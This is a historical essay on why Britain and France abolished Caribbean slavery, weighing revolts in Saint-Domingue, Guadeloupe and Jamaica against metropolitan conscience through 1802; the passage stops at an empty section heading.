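# Slave revolts, testimony and the abolition of slavery by Britain and France

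## Slavery in the British and French Caribbean, and who could end it

Britain and France ended slavery in their Caribbean colonies between 1794 and 1848. A French revolutionary assembly abolished colonial slavery in 1794, Napoleon Bonaparte restored it in 1802, and a new republic abolished it again in 1848. Britain's Parliament passed its abolition act in 1833. Each decision came from the metropole, the seat of government in Britain or France. Enslaved people in the colonies had no vote and almost no standing in court.

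Historians have argued ever since about why rulers gave up something so profitable. The rulers or the public may have come to think slavery was wrong, or enslaved people may have made it too dangerous to keep by revolting and escaping. The question matters for any people whose rulers don't need their consent, including people who might one day live under AI systems.

### The plantation colonies

Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, was the richest of these colonies. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *Slavery and the Haitian Revolution* puts its population at 500,000 enslaved people, 32,000 whites and 28,000 free people of colour, who were of full or partial African descent. Macmillan's *Revolution in the Colonies* gives 465,000 enslaved people and 30,000 whites. Both counts give between fifteen and sixteen enslaved people for each white inhabitant.

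Enslaved people also far outnumbered whites in the British colonies. Jamaica in 1754 had 120,000 enslaved people and at most 10,000 whites, according to Burnard (2023) in *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*. On the South American coast, Demerara and neighbouring Essequibo had some 75,000 enslaved people and 2,500 whites in 1823, a ratio of thirty to one, according to *The Demerara Rebellion of 1823*. Higman (1986), in *Population and Labor in the British Caribbean in the Early Nineteenth Century*, counts 775,000 enslaved people in the whole British Caribbean in 1807 and 665,000 in 1834, almost half of them in Jamaica. Burnard gives only 591,000 for 1800. Much of the difference is probably due to Britain taking St Lucia and the Guiana colonies, including Demerara, in 1803.

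Most of these people grew sugar. Higman estimates that 63 per cent of those in the British colonies did so in 1830. Edward Long, a planter who published a history of Jamaica in 1774, estimated that an estate with 300 enslaved people needed 900 acres and would make a profit of about £5,000 a year. Cut cane spoils quickly, so the mill stood on the estate and ran through the night at harvest. Managers sorted people into gangs by age and strength. The first gang, aged roughly 18 to 45, hoed the ground, planted and cut the cane, and fed the mill. The second gang, of adolescents and weaker adults, weeded. Children joined the third at about five, to weed and gather grass for the animals. Men could move into skilled trades, which were closed to nearly all women, so in the older colonies women came to outnumber men in the fields.

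The work killed enslaved people faster than they had children. In Jamaica between 1751 and 1775, deaths exceeded births by 3.4 per cent of the enslaved population a year, enough to halve a population without newcomers in twenty years. Traders landed about two million captives in the British Caribbean during the eighteenth century and shipped some 120,000 of them on to other colonies, yet on Burnard's figures fewer than 600,000 enslaved people were living there at its end. Owners in Saint-Domingue calculated, according to Macmillan's *Revolutionary Aspirations in Saint-Domingue*, that it was more profitable to work people to death and buy more than to feed and rest them well enough to raise families. British planters lost that option in 1807, when Parliament banned the slave trade, and the enslaved population then shrank in most of the sugar colonies.

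A white minority this small kept order by terror, which it wrote into law. Barbados passed the first comprehensive English slave code in 1661, and other colonies copied it. About ten of its twenty-three articles restricted enslaved people's movement, and, as *English Societal Laws as the Origins of the Comprehensive Slave Laws* (2021) explains, the code required owners, overseers and even indentured servants to act as police. France's equivalent, the Code noir of 1685, set minimum standards of treatment as well as harsh penalties, but officials rarely enforced the standards.

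Burnard uses two documents that give an idea of daily practice. One is the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in western Jamaica. In 1756, a year of drought, he whipped most of the men on his estate at least once and had sex, nearly always by force or coercion, with 22 of its 29 adult women. The other is a letter that an enslaved driver named Caesar dictated in 1780, addressed to his owner, Sir Charles Ferguson, in Scotland. After Caesar quarrelled with a white carpenter, his overseer screwed his thumbs together, gave him two hundred lashes and later two hundred more, flogged his wife and children for bringing him food, and burned down his house. Caesar asked for mercy and later came to Ferguson's door. Ferguson had the power to help, but he filed the letter as coming from "a runaway Negro" and did nothing.

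Whites also had allies among the Maroons and free people of colour. The Maroons, communities of escaped people in Jamaica's mountains, fought the British until they won a treaty in 1739, which gave them autonomy in return for catching runaways. Free people of colour also caught runaways in Saint-Domingue. British regulars and Maroons together put down Tacky's Revolt, a rising of enslaved Jamaicans in 1760. Some 60 whites, 60 free people of colour and 500 enslaved people died. No revolt in the British Caribbean succeeded in the eighteenth century.

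### Who could decide

Parliament could legislate for the whole empire, but Jamaica, Barbados and the other older colonies had elected assemblies, which planters controlled. The colonists held that only these bodies could make law for them. *Six months in the West-Indies* sets out their reasoning: they sent no member to Parliament, and nobody there could claim to represent them *Six months in the West-Indies, in 1825*

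The Crown had more power over the colonies it had conquered more recently. In these crown colonies, such as Trinidad, ministers could make law directly by order in council, and a governor carried it out. The Colonial Office in London oversaw both the crown colonies and the older ones. Its legal adviser James Stephen, the subject of *To Soften the Extreme Rigor of Their Bondage* (2010), began reviewing colonial statutes in 1813.

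The difference mattered most for amelioration, the policy of making slavery milder by law without ending it. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* records the draft order for Trinidad that the foreign secretary, George Canning, laid before the Commons in March 1824. It created a salaried protector of slaves who could not own a plantation, banned the whip in the fields, capped floggings of men at 25 lashes a day, and let enslaved people buy their freedom at an appraised price even if the owner objected. Ministers could impose these rules on Trinidad, but they could only ask the assemblies to adopt them. A speaker in Hansard's *House Of Commons* complained of the colonists' "utter refusal", though he acknowledged that Tobago had done something.

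Tobago had admitted enslaved people's evidence against free persons, but only in cases of murder and maiming, and under tight restrictions. Trinidad's order, by contrast, admitted enslaved witnesses if a clergyman certified that they understood an oath, but not in civil suits that directly concerned their owner or when a white person faced a capital charge. If only enslaved people saw a white man kill someone, their evidence therefore could not be used against him. Hansard records that as late as February 1830 the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, could offer the Commons only "an anxious wish" to see such evidence admitted.

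Planters had little trouble being heard in Britain. The West India interest was made up of the planters, merchants, creditors and members of Parliament who defended Caribbean slavery there. It worked through a London committee and ran campaigns that *Rethinking the fall of the planter class* (Petley, 2012) describes as well funded and carefully targeted. It could not prevent abolition, but it bargained over the terms, and the act of 1833 gave owners compensation and a period of apprenticeship, during which freed people had to keep working for them.

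Neither side could count on the support of free people of colour. In Saint-Domingue they owned a third of the plantation property and a quarter of the enslaved people, yet the law barred them from public office and many professions. Their first demand was equality with whites, and many opposed abolition when it came.

In France, the body that decided on slavery kept changing. The National Assembly of 1789 gave way to the Legislative Assembly in 1791 and the National Convention in 1792. Napoleon then made the decision himself, and in 1848 the provisional government of the Second Republic made it. The planters' lobby was strong at first. In March 1790 the National Assembly's colonial committee proposed to exempt the colonies from the new constitution and to prosecute anyone who incited a rising against slavery.

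| Date | In the colonies | In London or Paris |
|---|---|---|
| 1787 | | British campaigners found a society against the slave trade |
| 1791 | Enslaved people rise in Saint-Domingue (August) | The National Assembly grants rights to some free people of colour, then withdraws them |
| 1793 | French commissioners declare slavery over in Saint-Domingue | |
| 1794 | | The Convention abolishes slavery in all French colonies (4 February) |
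| 1802 | A French army fights to retake control of Saint-Domingue | Napoleon restores slavery |
| 1804 | Haiti declares independence | |
| 1807 | | Parliament bans the British slave trade |
| 1823 | Enslaved people rise in Demerara (August) | The Commons adopts amelioration (May) |
| 1831–32 | The Baptist War in Jamaica | Parliament reforms its own elections (1832) |
| 1833 | | Parliament passes the abolition act |
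| 1834–38 | Apprenticeship | |
| 1848 | A rising in Martinique (May) | The provisional government abolishes slavery (April) |

### Three explanations and what they predict

The conscience explanation is the oldest. Rulers or their public came to believe that slavery was wrong, and acted on the belief. British historians told the story this way from Thomas Clarkson, himself a campaigner, down to Reginald Coupland in 1933, as University of Cambridge's *Abolition of the Atlantic Slave Trade* recounts. On the compulsion explanation, resistance made slavery too costly or dangerous to keep, and rulers would have yielded whatever they thought of its morality. The joint explanation has resistance working through moral opinion in the metropole, with neither sufficient alone. Eltis, in *Abolition and Identity in the very Long Run*, comes close to it. He finds that African resistance was never enough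 by itself to end the slave trade, but that newspaper reports of revolts fed British hostility to the trade, and that without resistance abolition would probably not have come when it did. (Eric Williams's economic argument, that British capitalism had outgrown West Indian slavery, cuts across all three.)

The three explanations differ on when abolition should come. If conscience brought it about, it should follow petitions, sermons and elections at home, even when the colonies are quiet, and a bloody revolt might well delay it by frightening sympathisers. If compulsion did, abolition should follow closely on revolts and come first where rulers were losing control. Under the joint explanation, a revolt should bring abolition only where an organised antislavery public already exists to take it up. Tacky's Revolt was a huge rising with no such public, and slavery in Jamaica lasted another seventy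 years. This is evidence against a simple version of compulsion, but it does not refute it. The revolt did about £100,000 of damage in an island whose total wealth was some £10 million in 1754, and a defender can fairly say that this was too little to force abolition. Even when abolition closely follows a revolt, the timing alone does not show whether compulsion or the joint explanation is right. Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32*, calls the Jamaican rising of 1831–32 the "immediate cause" of the vote in 1833, which is consistent with both.

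The explanations also differ in who should have changed sides. Moral persuasion should have won over people with no stake in sugar, and some who stood to lose by abolition. Fear should have moved people who stood to lose from another revolt, such as ministers with garrisons to fund, governors, creditors and the planters themselves. The best evidence that persuasion and fear worked together would be people in Britain or France who had been content to make slavery less harsh until a revolt, or the way planters punished it, persuaded them that slavery could not be reformed.

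Public speeches are poor evidence of motive. A minister who feared another revolt had good reason not to say so, since the admission would have told enslaved people that revolt worked, and moral language made him look good. Letters, cabinet papers and governors' dispatches are better evidence, although their writers were often trying to persuade someone too. If ministers acted from conscience, they should have given the same moral reasons in private as in public, whereas if revolts forced them to act, they should have written about troops, costs and Saint-Domingue. If the joint explanation is right, they should have feared both a revolt and that voters would no longer stand for the killing needed to suppress it.

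Another test of why rulers freed people is what they did once the pressure stopped. A ruler who acted out of conviction would probably leave people free when they were no longer dangerous, while one who acted under duress would probably re-enslave them at the first safe opportunity. On the joint account, freedom is secure for as long as the antislavery public at home keeps its influence. France is the obvious case to examine because Napoleon restored slavery, but the test needs care. Where freed people kept their weapons, lasting freedom may show only that nobody was able to re-enslave them.

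## How the insurrection in Saint-Domingue made France abolish slavery, 1791–1794

On the night of 22–23 August 1791, enslaved people revolted across the northern plain of Saint-Domingue, where the largest plantations were. They killed owners and set fire to the buildings. Whites kept the main towns and waited for troops from France, who won ground but never put down the revolt. By the time the National Convention voted for abolition in February 1794, its officials in Saint-Domingue had already freed everyone in the districts they controlled, because they had almost no other way to find soldiers.

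### What the insurgents asked for

The leaders of the rising opened talks with the colonial authorities in December 1791. *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* (Popkin, 2014) recounts that they at first asked for freedom for themselves and their families, but not for the end of slavery. They wanted everyone else to work three days a week for their owner and three for themselves. The whites refused to concede anything.

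By October 1791, a story was already going round that the king had freed enslaved people for three days a week and that their owners would pay them three livres a day for the rest. A ship's captain repeated it that month in a letter from Cap Français, the main town of the north, in which he also wrote, "Freedom is their rallying cry." Colony in Crisis has published the letter as *Copy of a letter from a captain presently in Cap Français*.

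Georges Biassou and Jean-François, who led the insurrection after its first chiefs died, held their commands in the name of Louis XVI. Benot (2005), in *Documents sur l'insurrection des esclaves de Saint-Domingue*, prints letters to a parish priest named Delahaye that Biassou signed as supreme commander of the king's armies. In January 1793 a French official asked another priest, who had lived among the insurgents, why their leaders talked so much about the king and so little about freedom. The priest answered that he had heard, from a man who had heard it from Biassou, that they were fighting for the king and that the king wanted to free them. Benot suspects that ordinary insurgents put freedom first and saw the king as a way to get it. That seems likely, but it rests on third-hand testimony given under interrogation, and the surviving letters come only from the leaders.

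Some of those leaders tolerated slavery in the territory they held. Delahaye still kept enslaved people there with Biassou's agreement. In December 1792 Biassou returned one of them, a man called Fortain, whom he had locked up on suspicion of running away. According to Popkin, some leaders also sold people to the Spanish to pay for their troops.

One letter of July 1792, from Biassou and Jean-François, did ask for general liberty. Philippe Roume, one of the first commissioners France sent to the colony, told the Convention that Delahaye was its real author and that the insurgents had never wanted general liberty. Benot gives good reason to doubt this. Delahaye was an unlikely source for the idea, because when he held local office early in the Revolution, he complained that the police were too slack in hunting runaways.

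By the summer of 1793 the demand was more common. Toussaint Louverture, a formerly enslaved man who had become one of the ablest insurgent commanders, was then fighting for the king of Spain. That August he wrote that he wanted "liberty and equality to reign throughout Saint Domingue".

### What France tried before emancipation

France first sent soldiers. Some units arrived with "Live Free or Die" on their flags and had to replace that awkward motto with one about the nation, the law and the king, according to *The First Abolition Was in Revolutionary France* in Mississippi Free Press.

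The Legislative Assembly then looked for allies among free people of colour. In 1790 Vincent Ogé, one of their leaders, had started a small rising for equal rights without seeking the support of enslaved people, and the colonists had executed him with great cruelty. Since then free people of colour had also taken up arms in the west. A decree that became law on 4 April 1792 gave them the same political rights as whites but left slavery in place. They made up most of the colony's militia, so the decree gave the Assembly men to use against the insurrection as well as honouring a principle.

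Two civil commissioners, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, landed in September 1792 to enforce it. They had no authority to free anyone. As Nesbitt explains in *Sonthonax's Proclamation*, they swore to uphold slavery and crush the rising, and that winter they raised militias of free men of colour to help them. In January 1793 their troops retook the insurgents' main camp, but the leaders escaped into the mountains and regrouped.

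On 5 May 1793 the commissioners reissued the Code noir and had it translated into Kreyòl so that enslaved people could learn what protection it gave them. The code still provided for cropping the ears of anyone who ran away for a month. Sonthonax was still trying to regulate slavery less than four months before he abolished it in the north.

### Soldiers for freedom

Early in 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain, which made it harder for the commissioners to refuse concessions. Spain, which held the eastern part of the island, began recruiting insurgents by offering them freedom, money and military rank. Biassou, Jean-François and Toussaint all took Spanish commissions. Royalist planters negotiated with London to hand the colony to Britain, and British troops landed that September.

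Inside the colony, many whites refused to obey the commissioners. In June a new governor, General François-Thomas Galbaud, who owned property there, also turned against the commissioners. On 20 June he attacked Cap Français with sailors from the ships in harbour and forced them to flee the town. The commissioners offered freedom to enslaved men who would fight for the Republic, and drove Galbaud out with the help of those who accepted. Some 3,000 people died and most of the town burned.

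Accounts differ on who acted first. According to Popkin, the commissioners called on the insurgents to attack the town. Louis-Pierre Dufay, a white colonist who went to Paris as a deputy, defended the commissioners there. He told the Convention in *Rapport du citoyen Dufay, député de Saint-Domingue, relatif à la situation militaire* that servants and workmen in the town volunteered first. Insurgents from outside then arrived with weapons and offered to fight for France in return for their freedom, mentioning the Rights of Man. This version suited Dufay, since it made the black recruits look more loyal and the commissioners less reckless. It also exaggerates the success of the offer, because the main insurgent leaders stayed with Spain.

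Galbaud's departure left the commissioners worse off. According to Dufay, he spiked the guns of the forts and threw food and ammunition into the sea before sailing away with the fleet. Spain and the Republic were now competing to recruit the insurgents. Europe could not easily supply other soldiers, since troops were expensive to ship and fever killed them quickly. The insurgents were already there, had two years' experience of war and formed the largest armed force available to anyone. They had leverage because they could join whichever side offered more or keep fighting for themselves, and the Republic had to raise its offer again and again.

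| Date | Who decided | Who became free |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 June 1793 | Sonthonax and Polverel | Enslaved men who fought for the Republic |
| 11 July 1793 | Sonthonax and Polverel | The wives and children of those men |
| 29 August 1793 | Sonthonax | Everyone still enslaved in the north |
| By 31 October 1793 | Polverel, with Sonthonax | Everyone still enslaved in the west and south, outside enemy hands |
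| 4 February 1794 | The National Convention | Everyone enslaved in any French colony |

Dufay explained how freeing soldiers led the commissioners to free people who couldn't fight. Once men could earn freedom by fighting, every man claimed to be a fighter. The men then asked for their families to be freed too. They argued that women had not chosen to be unable to bear arms, and that the Republic could make them a present of whatever their wives had cost. They also said that "the freedom you have granted us, we already had", so only their families' freedom would count as a reward. Dufay admitted that the commissioners feared the men would otherwise use their new weapons to free their wives and children themselves.

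Spain could also hardly match an offer of general freedom. A Spanish commander could free the men who joined him, but freeing everyone would have threatened slavery in Spain's own colonies. Nesbitt reports that 15,000 men in the north voted for emancipation on 24 August, and five days later Sonthonax proclaimed it, granting the freed people the rights of French citizens.

Stein (1985) shows in *The Abolition of Slavery in the North, West, and South* that this proclamation applied only to the north, although Nesbitt treats it as freeing the whole colony. Further proclamations, up to 31 October, covered the other two provinces. Stein gives Sonthonax most of the credit and describes Polverel as a somewhat reluctant partner.

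The commissioners had needed an army, but they also wanted sugar, so they attached heavy conditions to the freedom. Freed people had to live on their old plantations and work there every day for a fixed wage, under strict discipline. Dufay, who was recommending the arrangement, said that they were in a sense tied to the soil.

Even this did not win over the main insurgent leaders, who reasonably feared that Paris would disown the proclamation. White colonists had sent their own deputies to France, where they convinced many revolutionaries that Sonthonax and Polverel were setting up a dictatorship. The Convention had put both men under accusation and wanted to try them. In the same week of August 1793 that he wrote of liberty and equality, Toussaint told the French authorities in a long letter that he did not believe their offers and would stay loyal to Spain. The two officials' offer of freedom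 would mean little to him unless the Convention confirmed it.

### Dufay's case to the Convention

The north elected deputies to seek that confirmation. Dufay travelled with Jean-Baptiste Belley, a black officer who had once been enslaved, and Jean-Baptiste Mills, a man of mixed descent. In Philadelphia, French émigrés robbed them of their money and some of their papers. One held a dagger to Belley's chest to make him take off his republican cockade, but Belley refused. The Convention admitted the three on 3 February 1794, and Dufay spoke the next day.

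Most of his speech was about treason and war. He told the deputies that Galbaud and the planters had conspired with Britain, and that their treaty with London included a ten-year delay in paying their debts. He said the commissioners had been forced to free people to save French rule, and that without the August proclamation France would have lost the colony and the white population would have perished.

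He then described what France stood to gain. He said the colony would need gunpowder and a revolutionary tribunal but no troops, so the Republic could keep its soldiers for Europe. France could also make soldiers of the colony's 400,000 black inhabitants, and those in the north had sworn to die in the ruins rather than accept a foreign ruler. To reassure merchants, he added that free workers would grow as much as enslaved ones, and that nothing was as expensive as farming with slaves. He exaggerated the number of potential soldiers to strengthen his case, since 400,000 was close to the colony's whole enslaved population before the rising, including children and old people.

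Dufay spent less of the speech on principle. He asked whether it wouldn't be more glorious, if France had to lose its colonies, to be just and let humanity benefit from the loss. He answered the claim that black people were naturally savage by saying that servitude corrupts people, and that a single white man had once been able to direct hundreds of black people without resistance. He said he had given up his own fortune with tears of joy. Near the end he called abolition "a great act of justice".

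Dufay had reason to play up necessity, because it was the best defence for two commissioners who faced prosecution. The defence worked. On the same day, the deputy Bourdon asked the Convention to re-examine whether circumstances had dictated their conduct. But the rest of the record supports Dufay on this point. Sonthonax had been defending slavery in May, and he widened his offer each time the previous one failed to bring in enough men.

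The deputies who answered Dufay talked mainly about justice. In the minutes, catalogued under Cambon and Vadier as *Accolades fraternelles et vive émotion lors de la promulgation du décret d'abolition*, Levasseur asked the Convention to act on the Declaration of the Rights of Man rather than on a burst of enthusiasm. Delacroix conceded that they had written a constitution without thinking of the people enslaved in their colonies, and asked the president not to let the assembly dishonour itself by discussing the matter further. The whole assembly rose and the president declared slavery abolished. Marie Dupré, a woman of colour who regularly attended the debates, fainted in the gallery. Nobody in these minutes defended slavery, and the decree offered owners no compensation.

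The deputies had the war in mind. Delacroix said that abolition would set an example to enslaved people in the British and Spanish colonies. Georges Danton announced to applause that "today the Englishman is dead", and in the same speech asked two committees to work out how to apply the decree without danger.

On 5 February some deputies wanted to remove the word "slavery" from the decree because they thought it would soil a French law. *Report de la rédaction définitive du décret sur l'abolition de l'esclavage*, in the Archives parlementaires, records the debate. Dufay objected that black people would believe themselves free only when a law from France expressly abolished slavery. He knew that the people he represented had good reason to distrust anything vaguer. Henri Grégoire, a priest and long-standing opponent of slavery, also wanted the decree to name slavery, because he wanted it to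 resound in the Spanish and British colonies.

### Where the decree took effect, and when Toussaint changed sides

The decree confirmed freedom that people in Saint-Domingue already had. It changed far more in Guadeloupe, where a French expedition brought it in June 1794 and armed freed people to drive out the British. French Guiana also applied it. Martinique never did, because the British occupied the island that spring and kept slavery. Popkin places the British conquest of Martinique and Guadeloupe before the vote, and infers that France had little left to lose by abolishing slavery. The conquest came in the weeks after the vote, although Britain already held several ports in Saint-Domingue and the danger to the rest was obvious.

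The Indian Ocean colonies, Île de France (now Mauritius) and Réunion, never applied the decree. They had no insurrection and faced no British attack. Wanquet's *A pro-slavery Jacobin, Benoît Gouly* describes how Gouly, the deputy for Île de France, appeared to approve the decree and then did what he could to delay it. He said he opposed slavery as a philosopher, but that local administrations should decide and that black people would be the first victims of a hasty abolition. When government agents arrived in 1796 to enforce the law, the colonists put them back on a ship within days.

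France's greatest military gain in Saint-Domingue in 1794 was Toussaint, who left the Spanish and brought the best-organised force in the colony with him. Whether the decree won him over depends partly on when he changed sides. Dubois, in *Toussaint in Power*, says he did so in the middle of 1794, when he learned that Paris had abolished slavery. Nesbitt agrees that he held out until that news arrived. Popkin dates the move to May, which leaves little time for reliable news of the February vote to cross the Atlantic in wartime. If May is right, Toussaint may have acted on rumour, or for other reasons. He had quarrelled with Biassou and Jean-François, and Spain was protecting slavery in the districts it occupied.

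Popkin notes that most of the other commanders stayed with Spain or Britain even after they heard of the decree. The decree alone was therefore not enough to win over an insurgent army. Most likely, Toussaint had been moving towards France for his own reasons, and the decree gave him grounds to stay, whether he heard of it before or after he changed sides.

### Conviction or necessity

Historians have long disputed whether Sonthonax freed people because he believed in abolition or because he needed them. Bar Shuali (2022), in *El caso "Sonthonax"*, frames the question as whether he was an abolitionist or a survivor. The evidence that he believed in abolition predates the crisis. In September 1790 he published an unsigned article in the newspaper *Révolutions de Paris* predicting that an African would one day sit in France's national assembly, as Belley did less than four years later. Nesbitt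 counts Sonthonax among the few people calling for immediate abolition when the article appeared.

But his convictions did not lead him to help enslaved people while he had a choice. He arrived in 1792 with power over the colony and used it to fight them. In his defence, he had no mandate to do otherwise, and he would probably have lost his post if he had proclaimed freedom earlier. Even so, between September 1792 and June 1793 he acted as one would expect of an official with no objection to slavery. His beliefs probably mattered later, when he had to decide how far to go, since Polverel faced the same emergency and was slower to accept general freedom.

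The argument that the deputies in Paris acted from conscience rests on the scope of the decree, which also covered colonies where nobody had revolted. Goncharova, in *Let the Colonies Perish, but Not the Principle!*, argues that the decree was more than a passing impulse, because the Society of the Friends of the Blacks had spent years preparing opinion for it. But the Society had discussed only gradual abolition, and by 1794 it had lost its leaders. Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's introduction to the *Decree of the National Convention of 4 February 1794, Abolishing Slavery* notes that many had fled or been guillotined as enemies of the faction that now ran the Convention. No organised antislavery movement was pressing the deputies that February. A universal decree also had a military use, since it might start revolts in the colonies of France's enemies.

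The timing suggests that France was compelled to abolish slavery. The Declaration of Rights had stated in 1789 that men are born free and equal. For more than four years after that, successive assemblies protected slavery, sent troops to defend it, extended rights to free people of colour and wrote a new constitution without abolishing it. They applied the principle to enslaved people only when they were about to lose Saint-Domingue. Stein calls the abolition decree a mere reaction to Sonthonax's proclamation.

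Necessity forced the Convention to concede freedom in Saint-Domingue, but the Revolution's principles help to explain why it extended that freedom to every colony. In 1794 it could not have re-enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, but it could have recognised their freedom and said nothing about the other colonies. It could also have disowned the commissioners, as the white colonists were urging, and hoped to reconquer the colony after the war. Instead it chose the broadest law available and passed it in a morning. Principle was the only pressure for abolition in the Indian Ocean colonies, and nobody there was freed.

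Revolt alone was not enough to end slavery. The insurgents held out against France for nearly two years without being offered freedom for more than a few leaders. A wider offer came only once France was at war, its white subjects had split, and Spain was recruiting from the same camps. Spain and Britain were also short of soldiers in the colony and under the same pressure, but neither abolished slavery. Spain freed the men it recruited, while Britain had come with the support of planters who wanted to keep their slaves. Both countries had slave colonies nearby that they still expected to hold. France had less to protect, and it had already publicly committed itself to the view that nobody is born a slave.

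## How France restored slavery in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848

France kept the abolition law of 1794 for eight years. For most of that time it was at war with Britain and relied on black soldiers to hold its Caribbean colonies. When peace allowed a French army to cross the Atlantic again, Napoleon Bonaparte set out to restore slavery. He succeeded in Guadeloupe, but in Saint-Domingue his army lost to formerly enslaved soldiers, and the colony became independent as Haiti. About 250,000 people in the other French colonies were still enslaved in 1848, when another revolution in Paris brought abolitionists into government.

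### Bonaparte's change of course

Some French politicians had tried to make abolition permanent. Niort and Richard (2009) point out in *A propos de la découverte de l’arrêté consulaire du 16 juillet 1802* that a law of 1 January 1798 turned the colonies into departments under ordinary French law and strengthened the decree of 1794. Bonaparte seized power in November 1799 and at first promised to change nothing. Fondation Napoléon's *Le rétablissement de l’esclavage par Napoléon* (2020) quotes his December proclamation to the people of Saint-Domingue, which called the liberty and equality of black people "sacred principles" that would never be altered.

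His reasons were military. Selin's *Napoleon’s View of Slavery & Slavery in New Orleans* quotes him arguing that Saint-Domingue would go over to England unless black people could gain their freedom by staying with France. The island might produce less sugar, he said, but France would have "one more citadel filled with friendly soldiers". In August 1800 he told his Council of State that he would speak of freedom in the free part of Saint-Domingue and confirm slavery in Île de France, where the colonists had never given it up.

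In late 1801 Britain and France began to make peace, and France needed them less. According to Fondation Napoléon, Bonaparte now hoped to dominate the sugar trade and, with Spain as his partner, to turn the Gulf of Mexico into a "French lake". Toussaint Louverture, by then the ruler of Saint-Domingue, stood in his way. He had just overseen a constitution that made the colony almost independent.

Planters and colonial merchants were also lobbying hard for slavery. They had an ally in Denis Decrès, the minister for the navy and colonies, who wrote that liberty was a food for which black people's stomachs were not ready. Blackburn (2007) says in *What really ended slavery?* that the British and American governments pressed for restoration too. Popular accounts often blame Bonaparte's wife Joséphine, who came from a planter family in Martinique, but the Fondation Napoléon rejects the story.

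Bonaparte set out his policy in a note of 27 April 1802, and the law followed on 20 May. It kept slavery, under the rules in force before 1789, in Martinique, St Lucia and Tobago, which Britain was handing back, and in the Indian Ocean colonies. It also reopened the slave trade to all of these colonies. The last article let the government rule every colony by regulation for ten years, regardless of earlier laws. The Tribunate, the chamber that debated bills, approved the bill by 54 votes to 27.

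Under the 1802 law, as translated in The Napoleon Series' *Law for Re-establishing Slavery in the French Colonies* (2000), slavery "shall be maintained" in these places. The government could write "maintained" because nobody there had actually been freed. The historian Frédéric Régent, quoted in *Reinstatement of slavery by Napoleon*, objects that the law did re-establish slavery, because the decree of 1794 had applied to every colony in principle. The law left out Guadeloupe, French Guiana and Saint-Domingue, where people had become free in practice. Bonaparte separately instructed his governors there to restore slavery when they judged the moment right.

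Bonaparte put Guadeloupe under the laws of 1789 in an order of 16 July 1802, without using the word "slavery". Niort and Richard found the order in the national archives. The government never printed it in the official bulletin, though it did print an order of the same day letting a hospital accept a legacy of 300 livres. Bonaparte probably wanted to keep the Guadeloupe order quiet because another of his armies was still trying to pacify Saint-Domingue.

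According to a draft filed with the order, probably by Decrès, freedom had produced idleness, vagrancy and shrinking harvests, while neighbouring colonies that kept slavery were calm and prosperous. The draft's other justification was that Black people in Guadeloupe had forfeited their freedom by fighting French troops. This was an afterthought, since Bonaparte had settled on his policy in April and the fighting began in May. Niort and Richard add that the island had been largely peaceful until the troops landed.

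Nothing in these papers suggests that anyone in Bonaparte's government had come to think slavery wrong. They are weaker evidence about the men behind the abolition of 1794, few of whom still held power. One who did, Victor Hugues, had brought the abolition decree to Guadeloupe and armed its freed people. By 1802 he was governor of French Guiana, and he restored slavery there. Fondation Napoléon says that the restoration did not trouble people in mainland France either, where no antislavery organisation remained to make an issue of it.

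### Guadeloupe

Guadeloupe had about 100,000 inhabitants, and black soldiers and officers of colour made up most of its garrison. In late 1801 they expelled the governor, Lacrosse, and set up a provisional council under Magloire Pélage, an officer of colour who insisted he was loyal to France. General Antoine Richepance landed in May 1802 with about 3,500 men. Pélage welcomed him, and Richepance began to disarm the black troops.

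Louis Delgrès, a free-born officer of colour from Martinique who commanded the garrison at Basse-Terre, refused to submit, while Pélage fought on the French side. On 10 May Delgrès issued a proclamation addressed to the whole universe, appealing to posterity and defending resistance to oppression as a natural right. Another officer, Joseph Ignace, led a second force towards Pointe-à-Pitre, where the French destroyed it on 25 May. On 28 May Delgrès and some 300 followers, surrounded on a plantation at Matouba, ignited their gunpowder, killing themselves and some of the attackers.

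Estimates of the number of people killed or deported, including in the repression that followed, range from a few thousand to about 10,000. In July Richepance took French citizenship away from black people and sent them back to their plantations. A later governor, Ernouf, published Bonaparte's order on the island in May 1803.

### Saint-Domingue

Leclerc, Bonaparte's brother-in-law, commanded a much larger expedition to Saint-Domingue. His orders were to win over Toussaint's generals with promises, then deport them, and finally disarm everyone else. Historians disagree about whether Bonaparte already meant to restore slavery there. BnF's *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase* gives the aim of the Caribbean expeditions as restoring the old plantation economy, which could easily have included slavery.

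Leclerc arrived early in 1802 with about 20,000 men. Toussaint had perhaps as many regular soldiers, but he had lost some of his popular support. As Popkin explains, Toussaint had forced most freed people back to plantation work, for pay, and given large estates to his officers. In 1801 he had crushed a rising led by Moyse, a close follower who wanted to divide the land more evenly. The French took the main ports, and Toussaint's leading generals, including Jean-Jacques Dessalines, went over to them one after another. Toussaint gave up in May. The French arrested him in June and shipped him to France, where he died in prison.

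Many ordinary people went on fighting. Blackburn argues that local leaders, many of them born in Africa, resisted far more consistently than the famous generals did. Leclerc tried to disarm the countryside that summer, which spread the revolt. Yellow fever was killing his own soldiers, so he had to send Dessalines and other black officers to do much of the disarming. Because he depended on these officers, he couldn't disarm their regiments the way Richepance had disarmed black troops in Guadeloupe.

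Then reports came that France had reopened the slave trade and that Richepance was restoring slavery. In August Leclerc complained to Bonaparte, whom he had asked to do nothing that would alarm black people about their freedom until Leclerc was ready. He wrote that he could no longer persuade anyone and lacked the troops to rely on force. In October Dessalines and other officers turned against the French.

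The news from Guadeloupe probably mattered more to officers who had accepted French rule and kept their rank than to people already in revolt. The officers may also have changed sides because the French were now losing. Dessalines had spent the summer hunting rebels for the French, but by October fever had left Leclerc with few healthy men. Still, Leclerc's letter shows that he saw the danger in the news two months before the generals left him.

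Leclerc died of yellow fever in November. His successor, Rochambeau, fought on with great cruelty. War with Britain resumed in May 1803 and cut him off from supplies and reinforcements, and he surrendered at the end of the year. Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804 and had most of the remaining French colonists killed in the months that followed.

Counts of the men France sent range from about 30,000 to more than 50,000, partly because some include sailors. Estimates of the dead range from under 20,000 to about 50,000. By most counts, more than half of the men died, and disease killed more of them than combat did. Nobody kept a comparable count of the colony's own dead.

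### Why freedom survived in only one of the two colonies

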